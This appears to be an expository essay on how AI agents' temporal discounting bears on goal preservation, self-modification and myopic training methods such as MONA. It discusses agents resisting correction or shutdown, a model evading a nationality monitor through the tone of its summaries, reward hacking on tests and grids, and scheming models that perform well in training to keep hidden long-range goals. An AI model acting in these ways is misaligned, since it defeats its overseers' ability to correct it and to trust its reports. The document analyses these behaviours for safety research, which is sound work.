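Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions (the part of the program that scores outcomes) from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, describes an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent refuses because its successor would burn books, which is terrible by the agent's present goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, as long as the agent judges the change by the goal it has now.

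Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the goal itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment in which its stored utility function is zero. An agent might delete a bulky part of its utility function that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from harming it. Miller and Yampolskiy generalise from revenge, arguing that an agent may gain by changing its goals whenever this improves how others behave. For an agent with inconsistent weights, those others include its later selves.

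The argument also leaves open what it means to keep a goal. If a hyperbolic discounter keeps its rule for weighting delays, the relative weights it gives next Thursday and next Friday change as the days approach. To keep those weights fixed, it has to change the rule. An exponential discounter doesn't face this choice, because keeping its rule also keeps the relative weights of all future dates.

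### Hibbard's proof and its constant γ

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) turned the argument into a proof. At every step, his agent chooses an action and the policy that will make its next choice. It scores each pair by a sum of utilities discounted by a constant factor γ, and switches to a new policy only if the switch is a strict improvement. Proposition 4 states that this agent never switches if the environment can't read or alter its program. This condition excludes Omohundro's vengeful agent, whose change works only because others can see it.

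Suppose the agent could gain by handing over to some other policy, B. Then B must do better than the present policy in at least one situation at the next step. Each policy's score in that situation is the same immediate utility plus γ times the value of what follows. Subtracting the utility and dividing by γ shows that B's choice there leads to a higher value than the present policy's choice. But the present policy, by definition, makes the best choice in every situation, so no such B exists.

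The proof needs a constant discount factor for the step that divides by γ. This division converts the earlier self's score into the later self's, so the two must agree about which choice is best. Hyperbolic weights can't be converted this way because their ratios change between Monday and Tuesday, so Monday's self may gain by handing over to a policy that Tuesday's self would reject.

Hibbard starts with a general discount function that assigns a weight to each delay, then replaces it with a constant γ in the section on self-modification to keep the formulas simple. Before that section, following work by Orseau and Ring, he describes an agent that counts every reward up to a set delay and nothing after it, which in his notation is a receding horizon. He concludes from Proposition 4 that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount. That follows for exponential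 discounting, but it is false for the receding-horizon agent he describes.

### Three ways to score a change of goal

Whether an agent protects its goals also depends on how it evaluates the future after a change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified successor will do.

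Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 0.5 at each step by doing useful work. It can rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 1, and it would then stop doing the work.

| Agent | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite because it expects a perfect score at every step afterwards. Such a rewrite is always among its best options (Theorem 14). Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and exploits the bug to set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, the program would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score.

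The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, as Theorem 15 proves. It expects to keep working after a rewrite, so it may damage itself by accident. The naive agent discussed earlier makes a similar mistake about its later selves. If its weights are inconsistent, it sees no conflict and so nothing to repair.

The realistic agent foresees that it would stop working, so it counts only the 0.5 from the present step. Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 16) that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The agent may still change its program, for instance to make it run faster. Hibbard had to assume that the agent leaves its program alone when a change makes no difference, but Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks such ties.

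They also assume a constant γ. They define the value of an action as its immediate utility plus γ times the value at the next step, calculated by the same rule. The last inequality in their proof depends on using the same rule at every step. A successor that would act badly at the next step has a lower value there. Its value is still lower now, after multiplying by γ and adding the immediate utility, so the agent doesn't choose it.

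### Extending the result to all consistent weights

In a footnote to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) state that Everitt and colleagues' results hold for any time horizon or discounting, because the utilities can be rescaled. This works for a fixed deadline. If the deadline is step 100, multiplying the utility at step t by γ^(100−t) cancels the discounting exactly, and setting all later utilities to zero enforces the deadline.

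But rescaling doesn't work for every scheme. Power discounting would need a multiplier that grows without limit, but Everitt and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1. With a receding horizon, the multiplier for a given date would have to change at every decision, so no single utility function would work.

A direct argument covers all time-consistent weights, including power discounting. It is not a published result. Keep Everitt and colleagues' assumptions that the agent predicts what its successors will do, and that changes to its program don't themselves alter the rewards or the environment. Assume also that a best plan exists. Let g(t) be the agent's weight for date t. At step k, it chooses an action and a successor to maximise

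g(k) · r(k) + [g(k+1) · r(k+1) + g(k+2) · r(k+2) + …].

By Lattimore and Hutter's criterion, a successor with unchanged weights ranks its options by the sum in brackets, possibly multiplied by a positive number that doesn't affect its choices, so it will make that sum as large as possible. A successor with different weights has the same actions to choose from, so it can't make the sum larger. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing its weights, and will change them only if its successor's behavior would be just as good by the old weights. The same argument applies at each later step.

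If the weights are inconsistent, the next self maximises something other than the sum in brackets, so the present self may gain by changing the next self. The best change gives every later self the weights that the present self assigns to each calendar date. The agent is then consistent, follows the plan its present self prefers and gains nothing from any further change.

With delay-based weights, a reward n steps away gets weight w(n). If an agent makes this change at step s, it will always give date t the weight w(t − s). This means that n steps after the change, it will value a reward one step away at w(n+1)/w(n) times the same reward now. Its later patience therefore depends on how its original rule treated long delays.

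### Agents with nothing to gain

An exponential discounter keeps its γ, even if it is capable enough to achieve more without discounting, because those achievements would come at dates it weights very little. In the rising-payment problem, an agent with γ = 0.9 expects to take 3/4 at step 3, which is worth 0.608 at step 1. If it raised its γ to 0.999, its successor would wait until step 31 and take 31/32. This larger payment is worth only 0.041 by the agent's present weights.

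A power discounter also keeps its weights, although it becomes more patient with age. At step 1 it has no reason to change its program to stay impatient, because it already prefers the plan its more patient later selves will carry out. It does have a reason to keep its clock accurate, since a wrong date would give its successor the wrong weights.

An agent with a fixed deadline has no reason to remove it. In the rising-payment problem with a deadline at step 10, a successor with a later deadline would wait past step 10 for a payment worth nothing to the present agent. The present agent would therefore resist having its deadline extended at step 8 and would not set back its own clock.

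The agent has no reason, however, to prevent a change that takes effect at step 11. Operators, or anyone else who gains access to the program, could schedule a new goal for that step without giving the agent a motive to interfere. If Omohundro's arsonist offered an extra reward of 0.01 before the deadline in return for a successor that burns books from step 11 onwards, the agent would accept.

An episodic agent is indifferent to its successor's goals in the next episode. During an episode, it has reason to preserve its weights, because a successor with other goals could reduce the reward it still expects. At the last step, it has no such reason. It also neither gains nor loses if the next episode is merged with later ones.

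That indifference makes the tie-breaking rule important. If the rule is arbitrary, the agent may give its next self a goal that spans all future episodes. The new self would protect that goal, so the accidental change could last, whereas the agent does not protect its short-range concern in the same way. If each episode boundary carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one accident over a thousand episodes would be about 63%.

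Hibbard's requirement of a strict improvement would prevent these accidents, because the agent would leave its program alone when it was indifferent to a change. The requirement would not prevent a change that brought even a small reward in the present episode. A designer who relies on episodes must therefore use external safeguards to protect the program from the agent, or at least make sure that the agent can't earn any reward by changing what its successor wants.

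### A receding horizon becomes a deadline

An agent with a receding horizon of two steps, deciding at step 1, gives steps 1 and 2 a weight of 1 each. If it permanently assigns these weights to those two steps, it will still count only steps 1 and 2 when it decides at step 2. In the rising-payment problem, it then takes 2/3 at step 2 and values nothing after that.

If the agent foresees that its unmodified selves would postpone taking the reward forever, its best alternative is to take 1/2 at step 1. The modification is therefore worth 1/6 to it. Any longer window gives a similar result. With H = 100, the first self fixes its window to steps 1 to 100, and the agent takes 100/101 at step 100. Only an agent with H = 1 gains nothing, because it counts no reward that a later self could affect.

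The result depends on when the agent becomes able to modify itself. If this happens at step 8, an agent with H = 2 will fix its window to steps 8 and 9 and take 9/10 at step 9. In each case, the self that makes the change gives the agent a fixed deadline.

A reader's comment on the blog post *Against Discount Rates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the same kind of change in an agent with a more gradual limit. At any moment, this agent gives full weight to benefits in the next year, half weight to those in the following 99 years, and no weight to later ones. The comment predicts that the agent would modify itself to measure these periods from the date of the modification instead of from the current date. If it did so in 2030, then in 2125 it would count benefits only over the next five years, rather than the next hundred.

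Self-modification can thus end an agent's usefulness. The controller in the earlier example planned six steps ahead and adjusted a machine whenever it slipped. If that controller could stop its window from moving forward, it would adjust the machine at the start and become indifferent after step 6. A designer who wanted a short planning window and years of service would get a controller that neither stayed flexible nor tried to keep itself useful.

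### A hyperbolic agent becomes more patient

For hyperbolic discounting, Miller and Yampolskiy propose changing the weight from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay from the present and m is the time since the modification. An agent that modifies itself on Monday still uses Monday's weights on Tuesday, when it chooses between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. Without the modification it would take the 16, so the modification is worth 2 to Monday's self.

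The agent still discounts the future after this change. On Monday, its weights for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 both before and after, but they no longer start again at 1 every day. At the time of the modification, the next step has half the weight of the present one. After 99 steps, the next step has 100/101 of the present step's weight, while an unmodified agent would still give it half.

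If the agent modifies itself at step 1 with κ = 1, its weight for date t becomes 1/t. For the variant of hyperbolic discounting with an exponent β above 1, the weight becomes t^(−β), which is power discounting. The modified agent's horizon therefore grows with its age, although its designer gave it a rule that was equally impatient at every step.

The change can greatly affect the agent's behavior. In the toy problem with rewards of 4 and 1,000, an exact planner with κ = 9 and ten steps of lookahead never sets out for the large reward. If it fixes its weights at step 1, it takes one small reward, sets out for the large one at step 2 and then keeps collecting large rewards. Over 200 steps it earns about 33,000 instead of about 800. A user might welcome this, but a designer who was relying on the agent's impatience to prevent long plans would lose that protection.

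Present-biased agents change even faster. Once such an agent fixes its weights to calendar dates, its extra penalty on later rewards applies equally to all remaining dates and no longer affects how it compares them. From the next step onwards, it discounts exponentially with factor δ, or not at all if δ = 1.

The household robot that averages Alice's and Bob's discount rates would also fix its first average to calendar dates. Its decisions would then shift towards Alice's patient preferences, as under the method Pitis proposed, but the robot would have made this change without anyone's authorisation. Its calculation does not take into account whether Bob should keep an equal say later.

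A hyperbolic agent needs no clock, but once it has modified itself, it must know how much time has passed since the change. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this is not always well defined, because time passes at different rates depending on a clock's speed and the strength of gravity around it. Suppose an agent modifies itself and then sends a copy on a very fast journey. When the copy returns, less time has passed for it, so it discounts the next step more heavily than the original does. If the copy had counted 49 steps and the original 99, their discount factors for that step would be 50/51 and 100/101. The problem can also arise without space travel, since two copies of a program can discount differently if their clocks show different times.

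### Why an agent might leave its weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an agent might not make this repair. Its designers may have blocked access to its utility function, or the agent may dislike changing itself. It might bind its later selves by outside means instead. It might wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing what it can do. Or it might find other work too urgent to interrupt. Their example is an agent racing to capture resources in an expanding universe, where even a few nanoseconds of delay put some of them permanently out of reach.

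Omohundro doubts that barriers would hold for long. He argues that an intelligent system would treat a block on changing its code as a problem to solve. Even if designers gave it an aversion to rewriting itself, it might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software that it could change freely. This assumes that the system can find a way around the barrier and that the gain justifies the effort. In this example, Monday's self would give up no more than 2 to secure the larger payment, so a barrier would hold if overcoming it meant giving up more than that.

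Waiting has a drawback that Miller and Yampolskiy's list does not make clear. Each self wants to fix its own weights, so an agent that postpones the change until Tuesday will fix Tuesday's weights and take the 16. Monday's self gains only if it acts on Monday. Likewise, an agent that hides its abilities for a year would give up any benefit its present self could have gained during that year, and would leave the final choice of weights to a later self that disagrees with its present one.

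The conflict between selves may also be less severe than it seems. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky warns that any discounting other than exponential forces people into war with their future selves. In his example, a person pays a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to reverse this. A reader replied that agents with different goals don't have to fight, because they can bargain or make commitments, and that the 2008 self should foresee the reversal and keep its dollar.

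Yudkowsky's claim is too broad because it overlooks date-based weights. The reader is right that a sophisticated agent need not waste money on a change it knows its successor will undo. But if the 2008 self can rewrite the 2009 self's weights, the 2009 self will no longer want to undo the change. Self-modification therefore gives the earlier self an advantage that an agent lacks in an ordinary dispute with another agent.

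Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent could not simply accept its future self's different choices, because if it found them acceptable, its present utility function would already reflect that. This is true of an agent that scores the whole future by its present weights. A designer could instead write a program that gives each later self authority over its own decisions, without including that authority in what the program maximises. Such a program would not be a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so neither their theorem nor the argument for self-repair would apply to it.

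### When the agent misjudges its successor

The theorems assume that an agent always chooses the best available successor. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that may fall short of the best possible discounted total by a small amount ε. They proved that after self-modification, the loss measured from step t can reach ε/γ^(t−1), up to the largest possible total of 1/(1 − γ).

The loss grows because the first self gives little weight to bad outcomes in the distant future. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, and the agent may accept a successor that causes it as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε. Suppose an agent can earn 1 or 0 at every step, and γ = 0.99. If a successor earns 1 at every step through step 917 and nothing afterwards, the first self loses less than 0.01 of a possible 100. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might therefore choose this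 successor.

With heavier discounting, this danger arises sooner. Suppose each agent tolerates an error of one ten-thousandth of its largest possible total. Complete failure then becomes possible from step 89 with γ = 0.9, and from step 918 with γ = 0.99. The same reasoning, applied to schemes that Tětek and colleagues did not study, gives about step 6,080 for power discounting with β = 2. With a deadline at step 100, complete failure can't occur before then, because each step has full weight and is worth a hundredth of the total, which is more than the tolerated error.

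These figures show what the guarantees allow, not what a typical agent would do. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human corrects it. They also point out that the loss is small when weighted by the first self's discounting, so it matters mainly to a designer who wants good long-run performance and uses discounting only to make planning easier.

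Other mistakes do not grow like this. Self-modification does not increase the worst-case loss of a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting. For example, if its utilities are wrong by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it can lose at most 2 out of a possible 100, however long it has been running. It keeps choosing what is best by its mistaken standard, so it keeps the mistake but does not move further from the correct standard.

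### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its goals will also protect them from its designers. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, which will resist if their designers specified the utility function incorrectly and want to change it. Omohundro similarly concludes that a chess robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess.

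A realistic agent may also remove parts of its program that its designers included on purpose. A designer might write an agent that updates its goals as it learns what people want, but the agent may achieve its initial goals better if it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent may remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since such rules usually lower its expected reward. In both cases the agent would preserve its present goals but lose the process that should have improved them or taught it more about the world.

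How strongly an agent resists correction depends on its discount weights and on when the correction takes effect. Suppose that, judged by its present goal, each agent gets a reward of 1 per step before the correction and 0 after it. The table shows the maximum immediate reward each agent would give up to prevent the correction.

| Agent | Correction in 10 steps | Correction in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
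| Fixed deadline, 100 steps left | 90 | 0 |
| Ten-step episodes, at the start of one | 0 | 0 |
| Receding horizon, H = 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 90.4 | 0.0043 |
| Power, β = 2, at age 100 | 91.3 | 9.1 |

The receding-horizon agent will start to resist the later correction in 901 steps, when that correction enters its window. If the agent had already replaced its moving window with a fixed end date, it would never resist that correction, because its concern would end after 100 steps. The power discounter becomes more resistant with age. At age 10,000, it would give up about 9,091 to prevent a correction 1,000 steps later.

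Inconsistent weights don't make an agent easy to correct. A hyperbolic agent objects to a new goal for the same reason an exponential one does, and it also has another reason to interfere with its own program. Designers who want to change its goals later would have to act before it fixes its weights, and they would then face an agent that grows more patient and gives more weight to distant corrections.

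*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a forum post, suggests that designers repeatedly change an agent's utility function so that it discounts only the future, and credit it with enough utility to make up for any it would lose through the change. An exponential agent with weights fixed to the calendar gives past dates more weight than the present, so if it thought time travel was possible, it might devote great effort to reaching the past. Resetting its weights as time passes would remove that motive.

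The same method could make an agent indifferent to the correction in the table. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would need a credit worth 90.4 for a correction ten steps away. An agent given too little credit still has a reason to resist the correction, and one given too much has a reason to provoke it. The designers must therefore know how much the agent expects to lose, which is difficult if they are correcting it because they misunderstood its goals. An episodic agent needs no credit if the designers wait until the episode ends to correct it.

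## Whether training on a short horizon produces short-horizon goals

Designers can safely wait until an episode ends to correct an agent only if the agent gives no weight to anything after that episode. In the results so far, this was true by definition, because the agent chose its actions by adding up rewards with a given set of weights. BoMAI works this way, and the hyperbolic agents that play Atari games also have their weights written into their code. A language model's code contains no such sum. Its developers put the discount weights in a separate training program, which adjusts the model until it tends to produce actions that score well. The trained model may act as if it had the same weights, but it may also have goals that extend much further into the future, or no stable weights at all.

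### What the training program does when time runs out

Even in simple simulated tasks, the length of the training runs does not determine how far ahead the agent looks. Developers often stop a run after a fixed number of steps and restart from a new position so that the agent meets varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that what the agent learns depends on how the program treats this cut-off.

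Many training programs estimate the value of each situation, meaning the discounted total reward the agent can expect from then on. After each step, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next situation.

If the run has truly ended, for example because a robot has fallen over, no more reward can follow, so the target is just the reward. The program also needs a target for when the robot was doing well and time ran out.

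Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and each run stops after 200 steps. Walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the program treats the time limit as a true end, the target for the last step is 1. If it estimates the value beyond the limit, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as for any other step. If the robot can also dive forward at the last step, which earns 3 but leaves it on the floor, earning nothing more, then diving is worth more than walking under the first rule (3 against 1) but less under the second (3 against 100).

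The program has no record of a 201st step, but it can estimate what would follow from earlier points in its runs when the robot was in similar positions. This works only if those runs cover enough situations, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions.

Both behaviors appeared in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Both agents trained on short runs. One had a true end at step 300 and received the remaining time as an input, and it learned to leap forward just before the limit and fall, like an agent with a deadline. The other trained with the second rule on runs of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, like an exponential discounter.

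As with the worn machine, an agent with a deadline needs a clock. Without one, the walking robot's program would get a target of 1 for some strides and 100 for other, identical strides, so its estimate would settle between the two.

A designer who shortens training runs to make an agent short-sighted can fail, because the result depends on how far back the program carries credit for later rewards, and a single line of code can change that. *Scheming AIs* similarly defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly rewards results, which may be longer than a single run or conversation.

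### Training each action on approval

MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, stops this credit after one step. A system trained only on the immediate reward for its task would have no reason to learn useful first steps, such as planning an essay before writing it. An overseer therefore also scores each action for how much it seems to help with the rest of the task. The program makes an action more likely if it has a high total of

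immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and gives the action no credit for rewards at later steps.

The method in *MONA* amounts to a receding horizon of one step with the overseer's approval added as a value at the end, as in model predictive control. *MONA* proves that if approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, the system acts as well as one trained on the full horizon. The method is meant to protect the overseer by basing approval on the overseer's forecast rather than the actual outcome, so a plan that works for reasons the overseer can't see earns no extra approval. The system can still gain by making its present action look better than it is.

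*MONA* compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards at later steps also count towards earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to solve it. A second model scores the tests for correctness, and the code is rewarded for the share of the tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that wrote the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. On average over ten runs of each method, the MONA model earned less training reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

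In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit without triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone of the summary to decide. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

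In the third task, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the released data for neural-network agents. Ordinary training ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%. With MONA, the rate was zero, and the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also eliminated cheating in an agent that cheated every time at the start of training, so it can remove the behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

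The coding result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. In a podcast interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that this model probably favored thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have earned the same reward at the first step. MONA would then not have trained the model writing the tests to favor either kind, and its choice would have depended on its earlier training. Lindner's team did not run that version of the experiment.

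The protection also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In a variation on the loan task, *MONA* computed approval by having a fixed copy of a model make the decision and scoring the result. The model in training learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy used it in the decision.

### The cost in performance

MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise, including good ones. *MONA* cites move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time. A MONA agent with a less far-sighted overseer would probably not learn such a move. The agent can still do better than its teacher. If approval comes from the value of an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner compares this to supervising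 a student, since he can often recognise a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

A longer training window recovers some of the lost performance. In the grid task, agents with longer windows usually performed better but cheated more often. A window of more than one step is also the kind of receding horizon that makes an agent's earlier and later selves disagree. *MONA* notes that later choices then affect the totals for earlier ones in ways that are hard to predict. It recommends the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer check, and considers better monitoring sufficient for the systems of its time.

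Such systems would need a practical source of approval, but the grid task used approval computed from a perfect policy. Heath replaced this with classifiers that learned from examples to predict intended behavior and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most setups only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so his result does not show whether learned approval would remain safe in a capable agent.

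### How a goal can outlast the episode

MONA removes a reward for bad long-term behavior. Lindner agrees with Filan that MONA does not address bad aims a model has for other reasons. *MONA* also warns that a model might pursue long-term hacks because of a "character" its developers gave it, even if its reinforcement learning does not encourage those hacks.

Suppose a company trains two models to write software in one-hour episodes. The first model's goal is for the software to pass inspection at the end of the hour, and the second's is for it to work well for years. If both write good code, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. Their rewards differ only if the second model gives up some reward for a later benefit, for example by accepting 0.1 less to leave notes for its next session. Training would then make that sacrifice less likely. It might weaken the model's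 long-range goal, or it might only teach the model not to leave notes.

Training on short episodes penalises actions that sacrifice reward within the episode for the sake of the distant future, but a model can care about the distant future without taking such actions. A language model may acquire this concern before reinforcement learning begins, when it learns to predict text by people who plan years ahead. Many of the goals in that text have no end date. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease usually wants the cure to last. If adding an end date to its goals would never change how much reward the model earns, training gives it little reason to add one.

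*Scheming AIs* describes how training could then preserve a long-range goal. A model that understands it is in training may seek high reward so that its developers don't change its goal and it can act on the goal later. Since this behavior scores well, training reinforces it. The developers would then learn little from the model's good performance in a short episode about what it wants to happen after the episode.

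One reply is that long-range goals usually make a model perform worse within the episode. Working out distant consequences takes time that the model could spend on the task, so a model that skips this work may score higher. Developers can also create conflicts deliberately, by offering the model a small benefit after the episode in return for a small loss during it, and training it to refuse. This should work best early in training, before the model can recognise such an offer as a test, because a model that recognises the test can refuse the offer and still keep its long-range goal.

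A broader claim, sometimes called convergent rationality, is that sufficiently capable systems tend to become coherent agents with long-range goals, however they are trained. The theory of self-modification supports only part of this claim. An agent that makes its weighting of future rewards consistent over time judges that change by its present weighting, so it gains nothing by starting to care about rewards to which it now gives no weight. A goal that reaches beyond the episode would therefore have to come from something other than this kind of self-modification.

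### Approval that looks ahead

In a 2020 essay that Filan discusses with Lindner, Richard Ngo objects that myopic training can reward long-term deception when the overseer's approval depends on forecasts. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the finished book to sell well and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. A system that had planned the whole deception could earn high approval at every step, even though no later reward counted towards its first paragraph.

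Lindner accepts that such a policy could score perfectly, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training makes small changes to a policy, and each change towards the deception would have to get more approval than an honest alternative. He expects the first steps of most such plans to look odd to the overseer.

Filan replies with a deliberately unrealistic example in which small changes lead all the way to the bad outcome. A system that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer slightly light-headed and more inclined to approve. The overseer foresees approving of the result, takes this as a good sign and approves now. A slightly stronger chemical then gets slightly more approval, and the process continues.

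The two agree that the danger arises when an overseer can predict that a plan will succeed but can't see that it will succeed by bad means. An overseer who sees no benefit in an odd first step won't reward it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is uncommon when a person evaluates the plan, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders might notice that a trick would work and bet on its success. MONA's experiments don't establish how common it is, because they used two-step language tasks and a small grid.

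### Asking language models about money

Researchers can also ask a trained model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implicit in language models' choices, offered models either $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the study estimated the later sum that a model considered equal to $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the discount weight at that delay was 1/2.

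A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. These results exclude models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic discount curve does not establish this, because a model's patience depends on the steepness of its curve as well as the shape. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.1 per month would want $7,000 in five years to give up $1,000 now, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month would accept about $1,830.

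The answers also don't show that the models would break their plans. All the choices were between money now and money later, so they test only stationarity, which poorly predicted whether the students in Halevy's experiment kept to their choices. A better test would be to ask a model to choose between payments in months 12 and 13, then tell it that a year has passed and ask again. Doubt about whether the money will arrive could also produce hyperbolic answers without any inconsistency, as in the example of the stranger's promise.

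The same study found that larger models were less likely to have cyclic preferences among outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. But the larger models' discount curve is inconsistent over time if they restart it at each decision, so on this evidence greater capability does not bring every kind of consistency at once.

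Models may also be reproducing what they have read about people. In an exchange reported in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. It said this reflected a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. Choices at a single pair of dates can't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting, so the model's answers didn't fully support its explanation.

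Later studies found less orderly preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A discounter should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger or the delay is shorter, but most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. If a model's choices don't follow any discount function, the theorems can't classify it as consistent or inconsistent in the usual way.

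*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a standard questionnaire with delays in days. The models' hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment 100 days away would keep more than two-thirds of its value for the models and about 43% for people. But the models' patience depended on the format. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

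### Whether stated choices predict action

There is little evidence that such answers predict what a model will do. *Utility Engineering* compared models' preferences with their free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But these answers were also statements rather than actions, and the questions did not concern time.

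Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer to testing planning by giving models a deadline. A model could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its stated preference had stayed stable when they swapped the order, so a stable preference did not mean that the model could apply a time limit.

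Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This shows that they can follow a deadline set by a user, but not that they have no concern of their own for what happens afterwards.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read Qwen3-4B's preference for short-term or long-term options from its internal activity with 99.2% accuracy. By adding a pattern to that activity, they raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, although stronger interventions degraded the model's output. Methods like these might eventually reveal concern for the future that a model does not state. So far, researchers have used them to read and shift one small model's answers about time, mostly in a financial task, but have not shown that they can measure how far into the future its goals extend.

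A more direct test would train models on episodes of different lengths and then give them chances to affect what happens after an episode by giving up varying amounts of reward within it. The models would have to believe that the later effects were real. A model that gave up reward to bring them about would have shown some concern beyond the episode, but a model that did not might either lack that concern or have recognised the test.

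### The length of a task and the reach of a goal

"Time horizon" is also a common name for the length of task that an AI system can complete. This measures ability and is weak evidence of how far into the future the system's goals extend. A model trained with MONA could carry out a month-long project if an overseer approved each useful step, even if it cared only about approval for its present step. Conversely, a model might care about the next century but be unable to complete a task that takes a few hours.

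The way developers train a model to complete long projects can affect how far ahead it has an incentive to plan. If they reward the final result, actions throughout the project get credit for it, so the model has a direct incentive to prepare for events weeks ahead that affect that result. If they instead reward each step for how useful it appears, the model may learn to complete the same project without that incentive. An evaluation that records only whether the project succeeded can't distinguish between these two models.
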